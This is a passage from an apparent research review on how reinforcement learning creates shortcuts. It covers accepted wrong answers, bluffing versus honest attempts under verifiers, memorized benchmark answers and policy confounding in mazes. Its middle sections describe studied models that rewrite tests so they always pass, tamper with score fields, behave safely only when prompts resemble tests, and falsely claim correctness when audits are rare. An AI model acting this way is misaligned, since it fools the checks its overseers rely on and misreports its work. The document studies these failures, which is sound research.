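To test this, Li and colleagues used a task and a model small enough that they could compute the exact probability of every answer to every prompt at each step. The prompts were the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers were the 100 strings from 00 to 99. The model was a transformer with 101,706 parameters.

For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one of the 99 wrong answers, so its error rate was the same in every condition. In one condition, each prompt had a different accepted wrong answer. In others, blocks of prompts shared one, and in the most extreme condition, all 64 prompts shared the same one.

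The base model was first trained with supervised learning on data that included a small share of the accepted wrong answers. It gave the right answer 44 per cent of the time and had a hack fraction of 0.128. It was then trained with reinforcement learning for 400 steps using Adam, with ten seeds per condition. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97.4 per cent. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every prompt, the hack fraction rose to 0.160 and accuracy reached 84.0 per cent.

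The contrast was much larger with GRPO and groups of eight sampled answers. The hack fraction fell by 0.103 when one prompt accepted the wrong answer and rose by 0.663 when all did.

The researchers then gave every prompt its own copy of the same transformer and trained each copy on that prompt alone. The hack fraction no longer depended noticeably on how many prompts accepted the wrong answer. When every prompt accepted it, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 95.9 per cent. The architecture and starting point were unchanged, so this is strong evidence that shared parameters cause the dependence.

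The results from the copies also qualify the claim that sharing suppresses rare mistakes. Most of the fall in the hack fraction from 0.128 occurred without any sharing, which left the fraction too close to its floor to show a further effect. The log-odds of the wrong answer against the right one, a finer measure, showed some extra suppression from sharing (1.00 on average).

Li and colleagues also tested the verifier's effect separately from the base model's. For each seed, they kept the same base model, which gave one wrong answer about equally often on all prompts, and changed only the prompts on which the verifier accepted that answer. With the learning rate chosen as before, training suppressed the answer whenever the verifier rejected it on a substantial group of prompts, even when it was accepted on half of all prompts. The suppression disappeared only when the verifier rejected the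 answer on no prompts. This fits the formula, because the pass rate soon rises above one half. In the main experiment the rise was more gradual, because supervised training had concentrated each mistake on the prompts where the verifier accepted it.

### Step size and chance

Training can amplify a mistake or only suppress it less, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The table shows the average change in the hack fraction under Adam.

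| Learning rate | One prompt accepts each wrong answer | All prompts accept the same one | Seeds with a rise when all accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 |

In every row, training amplifies a mistake that all prompts accept more, or reduces it less, than a mistake that a single prompt accepts. This difference also held for GRPO and plain gradient descent at every learning rate where training was stable. Whether training amplifies or reduces the mistakes depends on the learning rate. At 0.0003 it reduces both kinds on average, and at 0.01 it amplifies both.

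The figure of 0.160 is the average over ten seeds at the smallest learning rate whose final reward was practically as high as the best. The seeds varied widely, ending between 0.02 and 0.56 with a median of 0.11. Without the highest one, the average would be about 0.114, below the base model's 0.128. The experiment therefore shows that, under Adam at this step size, universal acceptance removes most of the suppression. Clear amplification appears only with larger steps or a different optimizer.

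A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the filter result, which can help or hurt. In the condition where one prompt accepted each mistake, a strong penalty stopped training from suppressing the hack. The hack fraction stayed at its original level, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

### Two repairs that fix the same number of errors

The theory has a practical consequence for repairing verifiers. Li and colleagues prepared a base model with two kinds of mistake. One was a single wrong answer that the verifier accepted on all 64 prompts, and the other was a wrong answer specific to each prompt. One repair made the verifier reject the common answer on every prompt, and another made it reject the 64 specific answers. Each repair removed 64 errors, counting each prompt with an accepted wrong answer as one error, so the two would look equal in an audit that counts errors.

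After training at a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7 per cent with the common answer repaired and 90.9 per cent with the specific answers repaired, a gap of about 8 points. At 0.003 the gap was 38 points. The reward during training was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reveal these gaps.

Sharing parameters across prompts explains most of the 38-point gap at the higher learning rate but little of the 8-point gap at the lower one. A control policy with separate parameters for each prompt still showed a gap of 6 points, presumably because the base model gave the two kinds of wrong answer with different frequencies. If the effects add up, sharing accounts for about 32 points of the larger gap and only 2 of the smaller one, and those 2 are within the margin of error.

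Li and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could reconcile the earlier studies. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were specific to their tasks, whereas rewriting the test file works on every puzzle. Nobody has measured the weighted fraction in either case, and the mechanism fits the results only loosely. Under the formula, Zhang's errors should have shrunk, but they held steady. The formula also doesn't obviously explain why Llama3.1-8B resisted a trick that always worked.

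The formula is incomplete even for the multiplication problems. The coupling between identical wrong answers predicted the direction of the exact effect of other prompts for 93 per cent of the averages checked, but for only 70 per cent of individual prompts. Other couplings between answers were about as strong.

### From wrong answers to cues

Nobody has applied this analysis to cues, but it extends to them easily. A habit such as "search when the tag is present" takes the place of the wrong answer. Each training prompt then strengthens or weakens the habit depending on the reward gap for searching on that prompt, how undecided the agent is, and how strongly the prompt is coupled to others with the tag. The habit should grow if training rewards it on many prompts and shrink if training penalizes it on most.

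As in the toy model, however, a mathematics problem barely weakens the habit, because a needless search there lowers the reward little, if at all. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of the tagged prompts are factual questions on which searching raises the expected reward by 0.30, and that searching lowers it by 0.05 on the rest. With equal coupling and an equally undecided agent, the average push is 0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.195, still strongly in favour of searching.

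In the tool experiment, the cue effect was zero at that correlation strength. The rule comparing the fraction u with the pass rate applies only when the habit alone decides the reward, so we can't infer from this result that u dropped below the pass rate there.

Coupling could also help explain why the cue's wording mattered, which the reward gap could not. If updates on questions marked WEB_INDEX carry over strongly to mathematics problems with the same line, but updates on questions marked CODE do not, only WEB_INDEX would produce a large effect. Researchers could check this by comparing the gradients on such prompts before training.

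The analysis gives competence a different role from the one Yang and colleagues propose. When a wrong answer is rejected on some prompts, a higher pass rate strengthens the opposition to it and weakens the support, so a more competent model should be less likely to amplify it. A search that carries no penalty has hardly any opposition for a higher pass rate to strengthen.

### Memorized answers

Reinforcement learning can amplify a shortcut already present in the base model without consistently rewarding it. In the clearest case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on standard mathematics tests even when its training rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that the model had seen many of the test problems before, and that training made it more likely to recall their answers instead of solving them.

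Part of the evidence is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to a text. As training with wrong rewards continued, perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500, a widely used test, but rose on the full text, so the model was getting better at predicting the answers and worse at predicting the problems. Both measures rose in LLaMA and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorized the test.

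Yan and colleagues also looked for where in the network this recall begins. They selected questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. On those from MATH-500, restoring part of layers 18 to 20 to its original values reduced accuracy from 98 to 86 per cent. The same change made no difference on LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of memorized problems.

The base model answered 78 per cent of those MATH-500 questions correctly in this test, although the researchers had chosen them because it originally got them wrong. Some answers may therefore have changed from wrong to right by chance or because of differences in testing. That leaves a gain of 20 points to attribute to training, and restoring the three layers removed 12 of those points.

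Random rewards do not always bring out useful behaviour. Clay and colleagues reproduced the improvement by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems. When they used 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, the model improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. An OLMo 3 model trained with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems fell from 86 to about 32 per cent on GSM8K, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only 2 or 3 points.

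Clay and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow set of prompts sharpens whatever the model already tends to do on them. This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo, because a model that already answers 86 per cent of problems correctly should have had mostly correct answers to sharpen. The narrow sets were also a hundred times smaller, so the models saw each prompt far more often, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of narrowness.

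## Shortcuts that replace a skill the agent lacks

The agent in the tool experiment learned its search shortcut while it was getting better at the questions that carried the cue. An agent can also learn a shortcut because it is bad at a task. If its honest attempts often fail, an easier behaviour that reliably earns a reward can displace them. Bottman and Oblomkov designed rewards that let a model choose between the two, and calculated how good it must be at the honest task to keep attempting it.

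### A certain reward against an uncertain one

In their code task, the model labels a Python function "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must add a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. The answer earns r if the counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't. The answer "correct" always earns b, because the verifier does not check it. Half of the functions are buggy, and for those "correct" is a bluff, a wrong answer that still earns reward.

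Like the experiments with faulty verifiers, this is reward hacking and involves no cue. But it shows how the outcome depends on the agent's skill, and it can be compared directly with the search shortcut.

Suppose GRPO samples n responses to one buggy function. Of these, k are bluffs and n − k are attempts at a counterexample, each of which succeeds with probability p. The expected average reward in the group is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting this from the expected reward for each choice gives the expected advantages:

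bluff: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

attempt: (k/n) × (pr − b)

If the group contains both choices, one of these is positive and the other negative. The reward gap for attempting is pr − b, so training favours the attempt, and honesty should survive, when pr is larger than b. Training favours the bluff when b is larger.

Bottman and Oblomkov did most of their experiments on logic problems in a simple language called Datalog. The model receives some facts and rules and must say whether a goal follows from them. To show that the goal doesn't follow, the model lists everything that does, and the verifier checks the list. If the model claims that the goal follows, it earns 1 with a valid proof and b without one. The bluff is to claim that the goal follows when it doesn't.

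In one set of runs, a bluff earned a reward of b = 0.6 and a successful attempt earned r = 0.831, so r/b was 1.39. But the model succeeded in only 66 per cent of its attempts, so attempts earned an average of 0.55, less than a bluff. In a group of eight with three bluffs, the expected advantage was about +0.03 for a bluff and −0.02 for an attempt.

The researchers then put the same model through preparatory training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. This raised its success rate to 77 per cent, so an attempt now earned 0.64 on average and the signs reversed. The table compares three runs from each starting point. Honesty is the share of unseen problems with an underivable goal for which the model's most probable answer says the goal can't be derived.

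| | Before preparatory training | After preparatory training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate of attempts, p | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| pr/b | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Honesty at the start | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| Lowest honesty in each run | 4 to 15% | 67 to 80% |
| Honesty after 160 steps | 20 to 47% | 78 to 82% |

Bottman and Oblomkov count a run as honest if it ends at 60 per cent or more, and as collapsed if it ends at 20 per cent or less. By this standard, all three runs on the right stayed honest and none of the three on the left did.

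Besides changing the success rate, preparatory training made the model surer of its answers on problems where the goal does follow. But it did not make the model honest under all payoffs. When the researchers lowered r so that pr/b was 0.93 for the prepared model, honesty in their single run fell to 18 per cent and had recovered only to 38 per cent after 100 steps. The unprepared model, at a similar ratio of 0.92, was about as honest after 100 steps, at 22 to 37 per cent.

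### Seven conditions

The researchers tested the rule in seven conditions: four on logic problems, two with code and one on school mathematics. The mathematics reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every reward doesn't change comparisons within a group, so this is the same choice with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. Here the certain reward is for "I don't know", and a collapsed model gives that response even to problems it could solve.

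For each condition, the table gives the ratio closest to the threshold among those where all runs collapsed, and the closest among those where all runs stayed honest. The number of runs is in brackets. The success rate p is the value measured before the training in question.

| Condition | p | pr/b where all collapsed | pr/b where all stayed honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 (2) | 0.95 (4) |
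| The same, after preparatory training | 0.86 | 0.60 (1) | 1.10 (1) |
| Logic, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 (1) | 1.07 (2) |
| The same, after preparatory training | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 (3) |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 (2) | 0.94 (1) |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. Of the six conditions with both ends, the range includes 1 in four and is slightly below 1 in two. This is impressive for a rule with no fitted constants, although some of the ranges are too wide to be very informative.

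The result also depends on when training stopped. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coding model's honesty fell from 66 per cent to 0, was still at 1 per cent after 60 steps, and reached 39 per cent only at step 100. If the researchers had stopped at step 60, they would have counted a collapse above the threshold.

In the mathematics runs, with a penalty λ four times the predicted threshold of 2.34, the model came to answer "I don't know" on at least 99 per cent of problems. This collapse included every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, because its behaviour depended on its average success rate across problems rather than its success rate on each one.

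### Improving before the attempts die out

Some runs below the threshold also ended up honest. At pr/b = 0.95, all four runs on the two-level logic problems fell to between 6 and 48 per cent honesty, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. The model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 during training, which raised the current value of pr/b above 1. At 0.93, one of two runs stayed honest.

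Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race. Below the threshold, each update makes attempts rarer, but the remaining attempts still teach the model to succeed more often. Honesty recovers if the success rate passes b/r while attempts are still common, but if they disappear first, the model has no attempts left to learn from.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran a control that replaced the verifier with a lottery. An honest verdict earned r with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not its list was valid. The expected reward was the same at the start, but improving at the task did not raise it.

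They ran nine matched pairs below the threshold, and all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with the verifier, five stayed honest, two collapsed and two ended in between. Both lottery runs above the threshold stayed honest, so random reward does not cause collapse by itself.

In the runs at 0.95, the success rate of the final attempts was 12 points higher than the starting model's. About 11 of those points came from better attempts and only 1 from attempting easier problems. The agent started with the same level of skill under both rewards, so the outcomes differed because of how much it improved.

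The researchers also simulated the race and recorded the simulation's predictions for the three-level problems at 0.92 before those runs finished. The simulation predicted that each verifier run had a 4 to 13 per cent chance of ending honest and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three verifier runs ended honest, and all three lottery runs collapsed. This only weakly supports the simulation, because simply comparing pr with b also predicts failure at that ratio. A more distinctive prediction was that the verifier runs would still do better than the lottery runs, and all of them did from step 60 onwards.

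Another pair of runs shows the effect of skill most clearly. The researchers trained the two-level model for 100 steps at a generous r/b of 3, once with the verifier and once with the lottery. Both versions remained almost completely honest, but the success rate ended at 0.87 with the verifier and 0.76 with the lottery. The researchers then lowered r/b to 1.23 and trained both models with the verifier. The more skilled model stayed between 89 and 99 per cent honest, while the other dropped to 29 per cent before recovering to 83. Both had trained for the same number of steps at the generous ratio, so the difference probably came from skill, though there was only one run of each kind.

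### When right answers teach the bluff

The comparison of pr with b considers only the prompts on which the bluff is wrong. In the code task, "correct" is the right answer to half the prompts, and training reinforces it there. Some of that effect carries over to buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore derive a fuller condition for an update to make the model more honest:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒc)/(Wₜb)

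| Symbol | Meaning in the code task |
| --- | --- |
| p̃ | The success rate of counterexamples, with more weight on buggy functions where the model is still undecided |
| Wₜ | How undecided the model is on buggy functions: the sum of h(1 − h), where h is the probability of answering "buggy" |
| Wₒ | The same sum over correct functions |
| c | The average reward lost by calling a correct function buggy |
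| s | How far an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy function |
| κ | The pull towards "correct" that comes from the correct functions |

For the Qwen coding model, Wₒ/Wₜ was 1.04 and s was 0.89 before training. Calling a correct function buggy lost all of b, so c/b was 1. Multiplying these gives a κ of about 0.92. An attempt therefore had to earn almost twice as much as a bluff for honesty to increase from the first step. In terms of the ordinary success rate, pr/b had to be about 2.1.

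The derivation replaces the coupling between individual prompts with averages for each kind of pair. It also gives only the direction of one step, but where a run ends depends on how κ and the success rate change.

As the model becomes sure about the correct functions, Wₒ shrinks and κ shrinks with it. A run with pr/b between the two thresholds, 1 and the starting value of 1 + κ, should therefore become less honest at first and then recover. On the two-level logic problems, honesty in runs with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99 per cent to between 84 and 94, then returned to between 94 and 98. The dip was far deeper on code, where Phi's honesty fell from 65 to 7 per cent at a ratio of 1.25 and had recovered to only 49 per cent after 200 steps.

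The researchers tested the cause of the dip by removing all correct functions from the Qwen coding model's training data. With pr/b still at 1.25, honesty after ten steps was 92 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in the ordinary run. But the model then learned the opposite mistake. Before training it recognized 80 per cent of correct functions as correct, and by step 30 it called all of them buggy.

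Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily did similar harm. When pr/b was 2, both code models still recognized 78 or 79 per cent of correct functions at the end of training, about as many as before. When it was 3, they recognized only 45 and 52 per cent. Calling a correct function buggy never earned a reward, but the strong push towards "buggy" on the other functions carried over to the correct ones. Based on the couplings measured before training, the expected threshold for this was a ratio of about 2.2. The effect on the logic problems was small at most.

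This carry-over resembles the search shortcut. The model learns an answer on prompts where that answer is right, then gives it on prompts where it is wrong. At a ratio of 1.25, honest attempts already earned more than bluffs on buggy functions, yet bluffing increased, so low skill alone does not explain all of the bluffing in these experiments.

### What the collapsed models can still tell apart

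A model that always claims the goal follows might have lost the ability to recognize when it doesn't. Bottman and Oblomkov checked this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They fitted the probe to the two-level model before reinforcement learning, and it distinguished the two kinds of problem with 99 per cent accuracy. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten collapsed models.

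In those models, the probe still scored a random problem whose goal follows higher than a random one whose goal doesn't, with a probability of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores of problems whose goal doesn't follow had shifted, so with the original cutoff the probe classified 55 to 98 per cent of them as problems whose goal follows, in agreement with the models' answers. The activations therefore still contained the distinction, although this does not prove that the models used it when they answered.

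The probe helps to identify the missing skill. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the right verdict on 99 per cent of problems whose goal did not follow, but only 77 per cent of its lists were valid. It was already very good at judging the problems, but less good at producing the evidence that the reward required.

### Limits of the bluffing experiments

The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted 30 to 200 steps. Many of the thresholds are based on one run at each end, and every code run used a single seed.

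The researchers also deliberately designed the rewards so that bluffing could earn them. On the logic problems, the verifier could have required evidence for both verdicts, and models trained that way remained 90 to 99.5 per cent honest. In the code task, running the hidden tests would have exposed every wrong verdict of "correct". Real test suites do miss bugs, so the situation is not artificial, but a real verifier would catch some of the bluffs.

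The threshold also assumes that advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by it could reverse the expected push, because these tasks have at least three possible rewards. Suppose b is 0.6 and r is 0.7. In a group of four bluffs and four successful attempts, the two rewards differ by only 0.1, while in a group of four bluffs and four failed attempts they differ by 0.6. After division, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both groups, so a gain of 0.1 counts as much as a loss of 0.6. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this would lower the threshold for the two-level logic problems to about pr/b = 0.77, but they did not train any models to test it.

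### The same choice in other kinds of training

Developers can create the same choice by adding two rewards together. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied combining a reward for correctness with one that is easier to earn, such as a reward for brevity. They prove that an idealized form of GRPO eventually favours the reward that the model can obtain more reliably, wherever training starts. If no response can earn both rewards, a model that solves 90 per cent of problems earns an average of 0.9 by trying to solve them and 1 by giving a short guess, so training favours the guess.

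This is the comparison of pr with b when the two payoffs are equal, so pr is lower unless the model always succeeds. The proof, like the lottery, holds the success rate fixed, so it doesn't allow for the model earning more by improving. In the experiments, Qwen3-4B solved 22 per cent of problems within four tries when the researchers added a reward for brevity, and 58 per cent when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers. They also found that a weight on the second reward that was safe at one model size failed at another, which makes sense if the sizes differ in how often they solve the problems.

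Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. Both models tried to cheat from the start, but their own programs failed the checks in their rewritten tests. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, received little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that always passed.

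With easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them honestly. The other, which still solved fewer, went back to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and cheating took over sooner when the limit was lower. Since the limit didn't change how hard the problems were, this suggests that the cause was the reward earned by honest work rather than skill itself. The models' early failures show that cheating can require skill too.

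Tests of trained models also link cheating to task difficulty. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more often as games such as Wordle became harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard tasks, but did so on 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of harder versions with the same exploits available. These results fit the idea that shortcuts replace failing skills, but they don't show what the models learned in training. A harder task may also give a model more steps in which to come across an exploit.

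### Exploits that grow alongside capability

Other evidence appears to point the opposite way. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, a team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research presented *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which finds that models can learn exploits while their ordinary performance holds steady or improves. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the four environments in which the team trained them:

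| Environment | Intended behaviour | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context-conditional compliance | Respond safely whatever the style of the prompt | Respond safely only when the style resembles a test |
| Audited self-grading | Answer and report honestly whether the answer is right | Always claim to be right when audits are rare |
| Proxy metric gaming | Write a good summary | Copy text to raise a score for overlapping words |
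| Reward tampering | Submit a working program | Change an exposed score field |

The researchers scored how well each model did the intended task and how often it cheated. They also counted how many steps an exploit took to become the model's usual behaviour. Capability here means performance on the intended task, so measuring it over the course of training gives the model's improvement rather than a fixed level.

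IBM Research goes further and writes that exploits become more frequent as capability increases, but it gives no figures for this. Exploits and task performance can both rise during training without one causing the other, since the same updates change both. IBM Research also calls the exploits broadly transferable skills, whereas the paper describes them as transferring in "structured but limited ways". IBM Research may have overstated the claim about capability too.

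The four exploits also depend on different abilities. To behave well only in tests, a model must recognize writing styles, and the style is then a cue in the ordinary sense. Changing a score field requires some understanding of the file format. In self-grading, a better model has fewer wrong answers to falsely claim are right. If two models always claim to be right, one that is right 90 per cent of the time makes false claims on 10 per cent of questions, and one that is right 50 per cent of the time makes them on 50 per cent.

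Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide more detailed evidence in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that some exploits follow the growth of a skill. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with incomplete tests that it could pass by cheating. The model first got better at the real task, scoring up to 0.49 on the complete tests, but its score fell to 0.12 as cheating took over.

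The researchers also repeatedly asked the model to assess the same solutions and had two other language models grade its replies. The model first got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the tests would accept it, and then at explaining how to trick them, all before it began cheating frequently. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the model's activations, cheating fell by 26 points while ordinary coding accuracy hardly changed.

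Comparisons between models of different sizes do not establish whether shortcuts come from a lack of skill. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but none eliminated it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less hacking in larger models, with the lowest rate, 11.9 per cent, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that such comparisons do not isolate size from differences in training, prompting and tasks. It also cites a benchmark in which the exploit rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning.

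### Competence at what?

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the cue triggered a search, which the agent could do usefully on factual questions. The bluff replaces an attempt that often fails. More skill should therefore strengthen shortcuts like the search and weaken those like the bluff.

The reward gap can account for both. For searching, it is the agent's success rate with a search minus its success rate without one. For bluffing, it is b − pr. A change in competence affects each gap differently depending on which skill changes, if the payoffs stay the same:

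| Skill that improves | Effect on the reward gap | Expected effect on the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for facts | Searching helps more on questions with the cue | Stronger search shortcut |
| Answering the same questions from memory | Searching helps less | Weaker search shortcut |
| Finding valid counterexamples | Attempts earn more, bluffs earn the same | Less bluffing |
| Rewriting tests so that they always pass | Cheating earns more | More cheating |

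The first two rows are untested predictions. The third has the best evidence, because Bottman and Oblomkov set the payoffs themselves and measured the success rate. In the fourth, Wu and Tang's models cheated successfully only after finding a better way to rewrite the tests.

Whether competence helps or hurts therefore depends on what the agent is competent at. A generally more capable model may be better at both the honest task and the exploit. Whether it cheats more then depends on which of the two earns more reward, and on whether it ever tries the exploit. This could be why the model trained by Beigi and colleagues first improved at programming and then abandoned it. Honest programs passed only some of the tests, while a successful trick passed all of them.

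The reward gap does not fully explain either kind of shortcut, because the cue's wording also affects searching, and carry-over from correct functions also affects bluffing.

The two kinds of shortcut also need different corrections. Adding mathematics problems that carry the cue can weaken the search shortcut. When b is greater than pr, however, adding more buggy functions only gives the model more prompts on which bluffing has the higher expected reward. The designer has to check the answer "correct", increase the reward for a valid counterexample, or train the model to find counterexamples before offering any reward for the bluff.

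## Correlations created by the agent's own behaviour

In the experiments so far, either the training data contained a spurious correlation from the start or the verifier rewarded the wrong behaviour. A shortcut can also form without either problem. An agent that always behaves the same way keeps seeing the same observations together, and it may come to rely on one in place of another. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* and built small grid mazes to demonstrate it.

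### The Frozen T-Maze

In the paper's main example, an agent starts at the left of a maze, where there is a signal that is either green or purple. On the right are a green goal and a purple goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. It sees its location at every step but sees the signal only at the start. Its input includes its past ten observations, so it can remember the signal.

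An agent that wanders at random needs to remember the signal, because it could be anywhere in the maze after either one. A trained agent moves up immediately after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest path to the goal. The two paths do not overlap, so an agent on the upper path must have seen green and can choose the right goal from its location alone.

Forgetting the signal doesn't reduce the agent's return while it keeps to its usual paths. To force agents off these paths, Suau and colleagues tested the trained agents in a copy of the maze with a patch of ice in the middle, which pushes an agent from the upper path to the lower one and vice versa. An agent that still used the signal would walk to the matching goal. The trained agents could no longer choose correctly, and their average return dropped. The original maze also allowed agents to cross between the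 paths, but the trained agents had stopped doing so.

The strength of this correlation depends on the agent's behaviour. Suppose the two signals are equally common and the agent takes the matching path with probability q. Then q is also the share of visits to the upper path on which the signal was green. It rises from 50 per cent to nearly 100 as the agent learns, although the maze does not change. An agent that chose its goal by location would earn an average of 2q − 1 at the goals, while one that remembered the signal would earn 1. Remembering therefore adds 1 point of reward when q is 50 per cent, 0.2 when it is 90 per cent and only 0.02 when it is 99 per cent.

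### Enough information everywhere, or only on the usual path

Suau and colleagues describe the problem in terms of what an agent can afford to ignore. Let the state s be everything the agent has observed and done so far. A state representation Φ keeps some of these variables and drops the others. It is good enough everywhere if any two states that look the same after the dropping also lead to the same rewards and the same future. Formally, for every state s, action a and next state s′,

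R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

A representation with this property is called Markov. If the equations hold only for the states that a policy π visits and the actions it takes there, the representation is π-Markov.

In the T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the signal and the current location. Under the settled policy, the location alone is π-Markov from the first move onwards. An agent that never moved would need no information, because its location and reward would never change.

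A π-Markov representation can also contain a variable that has nothing to do with the task. If an agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, the number of steps it has taken determines where it is, so it can act on the step count and ignore its surroundings. Suau and colleagues point to earlier studies in which agents relied on a game's timer or on background clouds that changed as the game progressed. The timer and clouds are cues in the strict sense, whereas the agent in the T-Maze needs its location to find its way and goes wrong only in using it to replace the signal.

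### Arriving at a location and being placed there

An intervention distinguishes the two kinds of representation. The trained agent always gets a reward of +1 at the green goal, because it goes there only after a green signal. If the experimenter instead places an agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward is +1 after a green signal and −1 after a purple one.

The notation for placing the agent is do(·), from the study of causation. A representation is confounded by the policy if, for some state and action,

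R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of difference appears in the probabilities of what comes next. The left side averages over the states that the policy actually reaches, and the right side considers every state that looks the same under Φ.

Suau and colleagues prove that if a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov one, the policy has confounded the smaller representation. Their proof is that without confounding, the smaller representation would satisfy both equations everywhere, so the supposedly minimal one would contain an unnecessary variable.

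The theorem shows that a settled agent can ignore the signal without doing worse, but not that it will. To check, the researchers fed the policy network the same observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the signal had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect near the goal, at the top right of the maze. The effect there was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000, so the agent had learned to use the signal near the goal and then stopped. Meanwhile, the signal's effect at the starting cell kept growing.

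### Older data and random actions

Two more environments test the same idea. In Key2Door, the agent must pick up a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In Diversion, the agent walks along the top row of a two-row maze.

| Environment | What the settled agent can ignore | What the test changes | Did more randomness help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen T-Maze | the signal, after the first move | ice pushes the agent onto the other path | yes |
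| Key2Door | whether it has collected the key | the agent starts near the door, without the key | no |
| Diversion | which row it is in | a sign forces it into the bottom row | yes |

The researchers compared two training algorithms with ten seeds each. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from the current policy's attempts. DQN is off-policy. It stores past experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it after the policy has changed. With PPO, the return in the altered environments first rose along with the return in training, then fell once the agent had committed to a particular path. DQN performed optimally in both versions of all three environments.

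DQN coped with the ice when its buffer could hold 100,000 steps, but its performance there declined when the buffer could hold only 10,000. DQN's random exploration ended after 20,000 steps, so the small buffer had lost the last of that experience by step 30,000, while the larger one still contained all of it at step 100,000. The variety of its data, rather than the algorithm itself, apparently protected the agent.

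More exploration also helped. When DQN kept choosing 10 per cent of its actions at random, the small buffer was enough in the T-Maze. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones stopped its performance on the ice from declining.

The same noise did not help in Key2Door, probably because a few random steps hardly ever take the agent to the door without the key. In a later version of the environment with two possible actions, a well-trained agent still takes the better action 90 per cent of the time when 20 per cent of its actions are replaced at random. It then has the key on about 99.9 per cent of its visits to the cell next to the door. Exploration therefore helps only if it breaks the particular correlation, which may take many unusual moves in a row. Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator, and enough of them can change which policy is best.

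### How advantages can protect against the habit

The later version of Key2Door comes from *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), which examines how the choice of training signal affects policy confounding. The corridor has cells numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts at cell 2, collects the key to its left and walks right to the door beyond cell 6. The reward is 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 without it, minus 0.01 for each step. Here the agent can see whether it has the key, so it doesn't need memory. In the test, the agent starts at cell 6 without the key.

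Policy-gradient methods can weight each sampled action by its value Q, the expected return after taking it, or by its advantage, which is Q minus a baseline V. The baseline is the average return from the agent's current situation. If the agent represents only its location, V averages over all visits to that location, whether or not the agent has the key.

Suppose a particular combination of state and action makes up a share p of those visits, and let Q̃ be the average value of all the other combinations. Then V = pQ + (1 − p)Q̃, and the advantage is

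A = Q − V = (1 − p)(Q − Q̃)

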